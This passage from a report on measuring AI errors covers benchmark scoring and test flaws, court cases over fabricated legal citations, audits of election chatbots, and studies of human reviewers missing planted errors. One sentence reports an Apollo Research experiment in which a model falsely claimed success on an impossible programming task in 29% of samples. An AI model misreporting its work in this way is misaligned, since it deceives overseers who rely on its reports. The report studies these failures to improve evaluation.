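| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. This calculation assumes that neither model's behavior changes with the penalty, but a model told that it would lose nine points for an error might decline to answer more often.

Overall rankings give this trade-off little weight. Artificial Analysis's composite index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses. The other 85% comes from eight tests of different skills. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the index in November 2026, but that ranking is very weak evidence of how often the model states falsehoods.

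### Supplied documents and longer tasks

Many people give a model documents to work from, and recall matters less there. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests this kind of work. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, a model reads case files and produces memos, disclosure schedules or deposition summaries for 120 private tasks. Three judging models grade each document it produces against a list of criteria and also compare it with the case files. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the document meets every criterion.

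Scores on the legal benchmark are far lower than on AA-Omniscience. HK01's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on the model's launch, gives 19.6% for Argon, 6.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The report does not identify the version of the benchmark, so the size of the gaps is uncertain, but Argon and Fable 5.1 rank in the opposite order on AA-Omniscience. Argon is outside the top three there, and with its 4% hallucination rate it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, against 68% for Fable 5.1.

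AutomationBench tests work that takes many steps. A model operates simulated business software such as email, spreadsheets and customer records, with up to 50 turns in Artificial Analysis' version. A program then checks the final state of the software for objectives, which the model had to bring about, and guardrails, which held at the start and must still hold. The score is the share of objectives met, or zero if the model breaks any guardrail. HK01 reports that Argon scored 51.3% on AutomationBench, 8.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But on AA-Omniscience v1.1, Opus 5.5 came second, ahead of Argon.

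The most obvious reason for these reversals is that the tests reward different abilities. A model with modest recall can still read a contract carefully, and one that knows the law may lose track of a long file. The tests also score abstention differently. A model loses nothing by declining a trivia question, but if it leaves a section out of a memo, it fails the criteria for that section.

A model's measured error rate also depends on the scoring rule. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. Its main score counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 13 only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). At 90% per criterion, the figure falls to about 25%. A small difference in reliability per criterion becomes a large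 difference over a whole task, and a test of single facts won't show it.

Longer tasks also expose failures that a question-and-answer test cannot. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* cites an experiment in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

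### How the tests themselves fail

A benchmark can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, runs tests on a model's repairs to real open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. OpenAI chose the audited problems because models often failed them, so the rate among the other 362 may well be lower.

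The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two faults don't cancel out. A faulty test may accept the original programmer's repair and reject an equally good one written differently, which favours a model that remembers the original over one that works out its own solution. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, but a separate research organisation, Epoch AI, rated it "Flawed" in September.

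Answer keys can be wrong even when specialists write the questions. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 it released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The corrected edition of this hardest tier has 43 problems, down from 50. Such errors matter most for the strongest models, because a model that solves nearly everything will lose most of its marks on questions where the key is wrong.

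Grading instructions are another weak point. In one example from the instructions Jackson and colleagues published for AA-Omniscience, a person's recorded height is 1.73 metres, but the grader is supposed to accept "1.75". In other examples, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the key has 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key has 28. Such slips probably affect few questions, since Jackson and colleagues chose the grading model that agreed best with human graders. Still, a change in grading can move results even when the models stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, and attributed a slight rise in overall scores to more robust grading.

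Some tests can miss the errors a user would worry about most, such as invented citations and false statements. AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, gives the judging model the submitted document but not the sources it cites. The judge may check only that citations are present, specific and well formed, so an invented citation can easily pass. GDP.pdf gives its judge the answer and one criterion at a time but never the source document, so a false statement that no criterion covers will go unnoticed. The legal benchmark avoids this problem by comparing answers with the case files, a check that Artificial Analysis added only in version 1.1.

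Results also depend on the test harness, the software that gives the model its task, tools and settings and collects its answer. For the GDP.pdf test, Artificial Analysis extracts each document's text itself and adds page images for models that accept them. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original file through each developer's own document feature and uses a different judge. The tasks are identical, but Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

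A model's name may not show how it was set up, and a test's name may not show which version was used. The entry for Claude Fable 5 in the August results specifies maximum effort and a second model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback, so the score applies to that combination. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gave Argon's hallucination rate at launch as 15%, citing Artificial Analysis, while the rate on version 1.1 of the test is 4%. The change of questions may explain the gap, but a reader who saw only one of the two figures would have no reason to suspect a difference.

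### What a strict test needs

A strict test starts from the intended task. A law firm that wants summaries of its own contracts learns little from a test of general knowledge. It should test the complete system on similar contracts, with the same prompts, search tools and settings its lawyers will use. The leading model varied by subject even within AA-Omniscience. At the benchmark's launch, Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. All the questions were in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries, so the scores are weak evidence about other languages.

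The items must be new to the model. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and replaced the 600 it had published. When it launched version 1.1, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. If scores on the public questions later rise above those on the private ones, that will suggest developers have trained on the public questions. Models that can use tools may also find the answers during the test. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, therefore gives zero to any attempt in which a scanner detects that the model looked up the solution. If a company's engineers fix the failures found by its private test and run the same items again, those items are no longer unseen.

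Asking the same question in more than one way makes a test stricter. One test in Artificial Analysis' index for models that make decisions checks whether a decision stays the same when someone reorders or rewords the options or negates the question. If reordering the options changes a model's answer, the model was not relying only on the facts of the case.

Wrong answers should lose marks in proportion to the harm they would do in that use. The evaluator should publish the counts of right, wrong, partial and declined answers. Anyone can then apply a different penalty, as in the table above, or calculate the error rate they need.

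People who know the subject have to check the answer key, preferably before seeing any model's answers. OpenAI audited only the questions that models failed. Such an audit finds correct answers that the test rejected, but someone must also check a sample of the passed questions to find wrong answers that the test accepted.

The evaluator should have no stake in the result. The scores in HK01's report came out with Argon's launch, and a developer can choose which tests to feature at a launch. Independence can also be partial. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written with GPT-5 may favour models from the same family. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses judging models from three developers to reduce this kind of bias.

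Finally, a score needs a margin of error, because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different result. For a test that scores +1, 0 or −1 on each of *N* questions, with *c* and *i* now standing for the shares of right and wrong answers, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √[(c + i − (c − i)²) / N]

For Claude Fable 5.1, with *c* = 0.68, *i* = 0.22 and *N* = 3,000, this comes to 0.03, or three points on the scale from −100 to 100. Its score of 46 is therefore hard to distinguish from Claude Opus 5.5's 48, though Carbon's 54 is clearly higher. Both Claude models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could measure the difference between them more precisely. Jackson and colleagues found that scores hardly changed when they ran the test ten times, which suggests that randomness in the models' answers has little effect. But all ten runs used the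 same questions, so they don't show how much the scores would vary with different ones.

### What a run without failures shows

For serious errors, a user may want to know whether the system fails at all. Suppose a company tries its system on 300 independent cases, drawn at random from real use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. But it can't rule out a rate of one failure in 200 cases, because a system with that rate would still get through 300 cases without a failure 22% of the time. At 10,000 requests a day, such a system would fail about 50 times daily.

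For *n* trials, the 95% upper limit is the *p* that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, the solution is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Independent trials, no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

This calculation requires the attempts to be independent. GDP.pdf records 500 attempts for each model, five at each of 100 tasks. If a model always did equally well on all five attempts at a task, the 500 attempts would contain no more information than 100, and a perfect record would support an upper limit on the error rate of 3% rather than 0.6%. Likewise, 300 questions made by changing the names in 30 templates may provide little more information than 30 questions.

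The trials must also resemble the cases the system will handle. A random sample of last month's requests gives little evidence of how the system will handle a customer who is trying to trick it, or a rare type of request that the sample missed. The count starts again whenever the developer changes the model, since the earlier trials tested a different system. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, a company would need about three million trials without a failure, and somebody would have to judge every result correctly.

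## Errors recorded in courts, elections and other real use

Records of real use can supplement test results by showing what happens when people rely on answers that nobody has checked. Court records are unusually good for this because most filings are public, anyone with a law library can look up a cited case, and the opposing lawyer has a motive to do so.

### A database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions in which a party relied on material made up by a generative model. He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that the party relied on such material. He also includes some decisions where one side alleged the use of AI and nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call. Readers can send him cases he has missed.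 An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), cautions that a crowd-sourced list can't be definitive.

The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, 2,022 on 5 September and 2,184 on 10 October. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports the October count and breaks down the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves account for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, and some entries record nothing worse than a warning. Among the lawyers' entries that include a dollar figure, the median is $3,000 and the largest is just over $110,000.

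Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by the website LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were quotations that do not appear in the decision. Filings can also contain invented evidence. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

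The daily rate of new cases seems to have levelled off in 2026, although the yearly totals are still rising. In April 2026 Charlotin said that the rate was still increasing and that ten courts had recently produced ten cases on a single day (interview in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*). He has since said that growth has reached a plateau, and his totals fit that description. His list gained about 5.1 cases a day between mid-May and early September, and about 4.6 a day over the next five weeks. Legal Reader gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, against 526 for the whole of 2025, which is consistent with a plateau if the daily rate climbed during 2025 and then levelled off. The slight fall in September could disappear later, because recent decisions may take time to reach the list.

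### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer who practises alone, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark case against his client, Affable Avenue. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) details what followed.

Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, spotted the problem within two days. He identified at least 13 invented cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman quoted. He wrote to Feldman privately and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive research subscription and could not verify some of the citations, then asked MacMull to check a new draft for him. MacMull refused and informed the court.

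Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his response, he invoked the scribes of the ancient library of Ashurbanipal and contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case of this kind. He included a quotation that appeared to come from the *Mata* decision but was from an article about it. In August, while waiting for a hearing on his earlier errors, Feldman filed another brief that relied on a non-existent case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had correctly cited the case he needed, which has a similar name, in an earlier letter.

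At the hearing Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google, run some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, put the original brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then run it through AI once more. He admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself. He suspected that the automated review had introduced the errors, but Failla did not believe this. She found that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had failed to verify them.

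We therefore have only Feldman's word that the three rounds of AI review took place, and he was not a reliable witness. If they did, they let 14 false citations through or added some of their own. Either way, a lawyer who looked up each case would have found the fakes. Feldman knew of a bar association library where he could have used the standard legal databases for free, but he said he had not had time to go.

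Judge Failla struck out Feldman's filings and, on 5 February 2026, entered default judgment against his client, Affable, which lost without a ruling on its defence. Such a severe sanction requires bad faith, which Failla found because Feldman either knew that his method was likely to produce false citations or avoided finding out. She also stressed that he had repeated the error after explicit warnings.

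MacMull then claimed $43,086.59 for his work on the matter, and on 9 October Failla ordered Feldman to pay him $38,877.59. The National Law Review (2026) reports that she accepted MacMull's rate of $575 an hour. The claim therefore covered at most about 75 hours, including time spent on the claim itself, and looking up 60 citations would have taken a small fraction of that time.

### The duty to verify

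Feldman broke Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is older than language models. Under this rule, a lawyer who files a document certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a reasonable argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. Failla applied this standard, writing that even if she had believed Feldman's whole account, he would still have violated the rule by citing cases he had not read. She did not object to the use of AI for research and writing.

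A lawyer's duty to read cited cases is stricter than a duty to confirm that they exist. A program that looks up every citation in a legal database could catch invented cases, but it would miss real cases that the brief misdescribes. Removing the fake citations may also not be enough. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a 2025 case in Oregon, lawyers deleted the invented cases from a filing but left the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup rather than a correction.

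Relying on the model to check its own output has also failed. In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot he had used to write it, to correct the errors, then filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In *Mata*, two lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions they had cited, after their opponents questioned the cases. ChatGPT had generated the copies too, and they contained further false citations. The lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000.

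A court may still rule for a lawyer who files false citations. The Louisiana judge granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Even then, the opposing side and the court have spent time searching for decisions that do not exist.

### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

A false citation enters Charlotin's list only after several things have happened. Somebody must notice it, a court must discuss it in a decision, and the decision must reach Charlotin. Roughly,

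recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with false material × share detected and discussed × share that reaches the list

The 587 recorded cases do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents American lawyers have filed with the help of AI since 2023, or how many false citations went unnoticed. If lawyers had filed 50,000 such documents, the recorded cases would be about 1.2% of them, and if they had filed five million, about 0.01% (both totals are invented).

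The same gap undermines comparisons between tools. The AFP report suggests that specialised legal products are more reliable than general chatbots, since most people in the database had used general chatbots. But courts often do not know which tool produced an error. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American lawyers' entries. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, while roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. The legal products would have a higher rate of recorded errors per use if lawyers used ChatGPT ten times as often for research, but a lower rate, as AFP suggests, if lawyers used the legal products more.

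Trends are just as hard to interpret. An increase in cases could mean more AI-assisted filings, more errors per filing, or more careful opponents. Failla's award to MacMull gives other lawyers a financial reason to look for such errors, so detection may well improve even if filings do not get worse. But opposing lawyers are not always a reliable safeguard. A federal judge in Mississippi recently sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a civil case for citing cases that did not exist.

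Some courts now require lawyers to label anything they produced with AI. The labels would provide a partial count of filings made with AI, which is needed to calculate an error rate, but they do not test whether a document is right. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, expects the labels to become useless because AI is entering nearly all the software lawyers use. If he is right, it would be better to draw a random sample of filings, labelled or not, and look up every citation in them. That would give a rate of false citations per filing, including those that opponents missed, though it would not show which came from a model.

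### Audits of live chatbots

An audit of a public chatbot avoids part of this problem because the auditors choose the questions and can count every answer. Many such audits have covered elections. Voting rules are a demanding test for a chatbot because, as States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) points out, they vary between states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election. An answer that was right for another state or for the last election can keep someone from voting.

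In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) collected answers to real voters' questions from seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The questions covered voting rules, candidates, policies and likely winners. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Across all the questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

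Error rates varied widely around the average. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave a voter in Michigan deadlines for online and postal registration that were later than the real ones.

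Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had collected some of the answers through an application programming interface (API), a connection for other software, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared API and website answers and found them similar. The objection is fair as a point about method, since voters use the finished product. But Anthropic said only that safeguards *may* have been missing, while IFPG had at least run a comparison, if only an internal one.

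The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested how chatbots' answers change over time. From mid-July 2026 it put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks, or about 7,700 answers if no day was missed. According to TRT Haber (2026), its report found that the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods, but gave different answers to the same question on different days. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. A test on a single day would have missed this inconsistency.

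In the Full Fact test, Gemini derived a wrong figure from two correct ones. On 4 August, it was asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August, so its answer wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. Someone who looked up both source figures would have confirmed them and could still have missed the mistake.

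The chatbots also gave outdated answers. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, though it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. In an earlier BBC test, ChatGPT claimed that Rishi Sunak was still prime minister. BBC journalists and specialists judged that 51% of the chatbots' answers about news in that test had significant issues, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% contained factual errors. The first figure is much larger because the reviewers also marked answers down for bias and for how they represented the BBC's reporting.

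Chatbots do not always use published corrections. In a separate test, Full Fact questioned chatbots about false stories before and after it published corrections. Grok and one Gemini model later used a correction to explain that some images of Earth were AI-generated, but two other Gemini models kept giving incorrect information.

### Why the audits disagree

Other election audits have reported far higher error rates than IFPG's. Forum AI, which evaluates models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Its later study of eight models, published the day before the November vote, found errors in almost 40%. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, found at least one factual error in 32.5% of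 the answers it examined, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026).

| Audit | Answers counted | Share counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, October 2026 | All questions | 5.1% (clear factual error) |
| IFPG, October 2026 | How to vote | 13.9% (outdated or inaccurate) |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | Election questions | 32.5% (at least one factual error) |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election questions | Nearly 36% (at least one factual error) |
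| Forum AI, November 2026 | Election questions | Almost 40% (at least one factual error) |

The auditors tested different models with different questions, and what counts as an error is partly their decision. The length of the answers may matter as much, because an answer with more claims has more chances to contain an error. If a chatbot gets 2% of its claims wrong, independently of one another, about 10% of its five-claim answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 33% of its 20-claim answers. Auditors could show this effect by publishing the number of claims they checked.

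Forum AI's November figure deserves the least weight because, according to Infobae, AFP reported it without giving the number of questions or explaining the scoring. The study's examples are still informative. In one, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, when the deadline was a week earlier.

A model's performance can also depend on the language of the question. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue evaluated six models on 2,400 questions and answers about elections in ten states. On some general questions, performance in English and Spanish differed by an average of 16%.

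Even a sound audit goes out of date quickly, because companies change their products without notice. CyberScoop describes a study with two rounds of voter questions. Google's AI answered the first round with written summaries. Before the second, in February 2026, it suddenly began giving only links when users asked about elections in a private browsing window. By then, an error rate for the summaries would have been of little use to those users.

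### From wrong answers to harm

None of these audits counted voters who missed a deadline because of a chatbot. Counting them would require finding people who had received a wrong answer and learning whether they believed it and whether they checked it with the election office. A survey cited by Infobae suggests that many would be careful. Two in five Americans had used AI tools to look for election information, but only 40% trusted such tools on when, where and how to vote.

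Research on what people learn from chatbots is more reassuring than the audits. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that around one in eight British voters used chatbots for political information at the 2024 general election. The institute also tested how using a chatbot affected people's knowledge of political issues, and found little evidence that it left them less informed. This is a serious objection to treating an audit's error rate as a measure of public ignorance, because a chatbot that is wrong about one fact in 20 may still teach its users a good deal. But the finding concerns political issues in general, and a voter who is better informed about those issues could still miss the chance to vote if a chatbot gives them the wrong registration deadline.

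An error rate should also be compared with that of whatever people would have used instead. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert said that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class managed this with an ordinary search engine. So for broad questions about propaganda, an unchecked chatbot may be no worse than an unchecked search. But for a registration deadline, a one-in-three error rate compares badly with the obvious alternative, the election office's own website.

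Court records provide the evidence of harm that the audits lack. Affable lost its case, MacMull spent weeks on somebody else's citations, and judges had to search for decisions that did not exist. These records prove that unchecked outputs cause real losses and show how, but not how often. The audits measure how often answers are wrong without measuring how often anyone acts on them. Multiplying an audit's error rate by the losses in the court cases would be a mistake, because the audits and the cases involve different people asking different questions.

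Benchmarks do not fill the gap either. On the knowledge benchmark described earlier, the leading model's wrong answers fell sharply in the year to November 2026, but the number of court cases involving AI errors did not fall. This does not refute the benchmark, because use may have grown faster than the models improved, many litigants may be using older or weaker models, and opponents may be catching more errors.

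The audits are more comparable to the benchmark because they also count answers. They suggest that a model's score on difficult facts is a poor guide to its accuracy on easy questions whose answers change, such as voting deadlines. Claude models were among the best on the benchmark, but Claude did worst of the three chatbots for which NPR gave separate figures on voting.

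## Whether people catch the errors when they review outputs

The usual safeguard against wrong outputs is to have a person read each output before anyone acts on it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, warns that the assumption that people will review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true". Several recent experiments have tested this assumption by deliberately giving people wrong outputs and recording what they did.

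### Physicians and planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

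*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians who received sound recommendations ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

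These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice still ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases. Some of them may never have looked at the flawed advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice but not that it is worse than no advice.

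### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared people who had a chatbot with people who worked alone. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants with the chatbot could consult it as often as they liked, but did not know that it would give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

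AI Productivity's *UPenn Study* reports on 359 participants who were given puzzles to solve. Those who consulted a chatbot followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. A reviewer who behaved the same way would reject about 20% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. If 10% of a model's answers were wrong, about 8.7% of the answers this reviewer accepted would still be wrong. Professional reviewers may well do better, because the puzzles were designed to mislead and the participants were asked to solve them, not to look for mistakes.

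Another newsletter, *The AI Mind Trick*, reports that participants scored about 25 points higher than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. On those figures, access to the chatbot raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than three times in eight. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but they also describe it as "not inherently irrational", according to *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026). Someone who defers to a good model can become more accurate overall while catching almost none of its errors.

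### The public and medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a description of a patient, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

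Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and most participants in every group chose wrongly.

Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases when talking with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Many participants also failed to use a correct suggestion they had received. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers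 were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Some participants noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them, but others had little chance of noticing them. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Newer models may give fewer bad suggestions, but they still depend on what the user tells them. Developers cannot easily find these problems without human participants, because neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do.

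### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. To distinguish it from lack of knowledge, an experiment has to show that people do worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. Shaw and Nave's results show this, as does an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, for which researchers deliberately chose a model that usually got the questions wrong. People without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and were willing to admit ignorance 44% of the time. With the model, those figures fell to 9% and 3%. Offering money raised them to only 16% and 8%, so lack of effort is at most part of the explanation.

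Confident wording probably contributes, but there is less evidence for it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot sounded confident when it was wrong, so their study does not show how people would have treated a hesitant wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the effect of fluent language plausible but notes that the studies it identified did not test it directly. Early studies mentioned in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) suggest that hedged answers can also foster reliance, because users come to trust the model's apparent caution.

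Time pressure could have the same effect. Qazi and colleagues allowed both groups an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so time does not explain the difference between the groups, and the trial cannot show whether more time would have helped.

Finally, errors may become so rare that looking for them feels pointless. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are wrong and each output takes five minutes to review. A reviewer then works for more than eight hours, on average, for each error she could catch. Errors were far more common in the experiments. Qazi and colleagues planted them in half of the recommendations, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time. If people grow less careful when errors are rare, results like these overstate how well reviewers would do with a system that rarely makes them.

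### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

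Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
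| Only silent approval by a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. Reviewers may have read the code before approving it this way, but they left no evidence of it. If the shares and the volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold.

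The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that much of the lost review had contributed little. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may see different results.

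Public projects show a weaker version of the pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations on GitHub and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

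Developers still have work to check when an AI does the first review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of developers surveyed checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. The survey did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by AI increasing the volume of code to review.

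### Whether better models make people rely on them more

The *GPT-4 System Card* predicted that overreliance "likely increases with model capability and reach". OpenAI reasoned that mistakes become harder for an ordinary user to detect, and that people challenge the model's answers less often as general trust in it grows.

Later studies support both reasons. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, draws on earlier experiments to report that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify independently. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants with high trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

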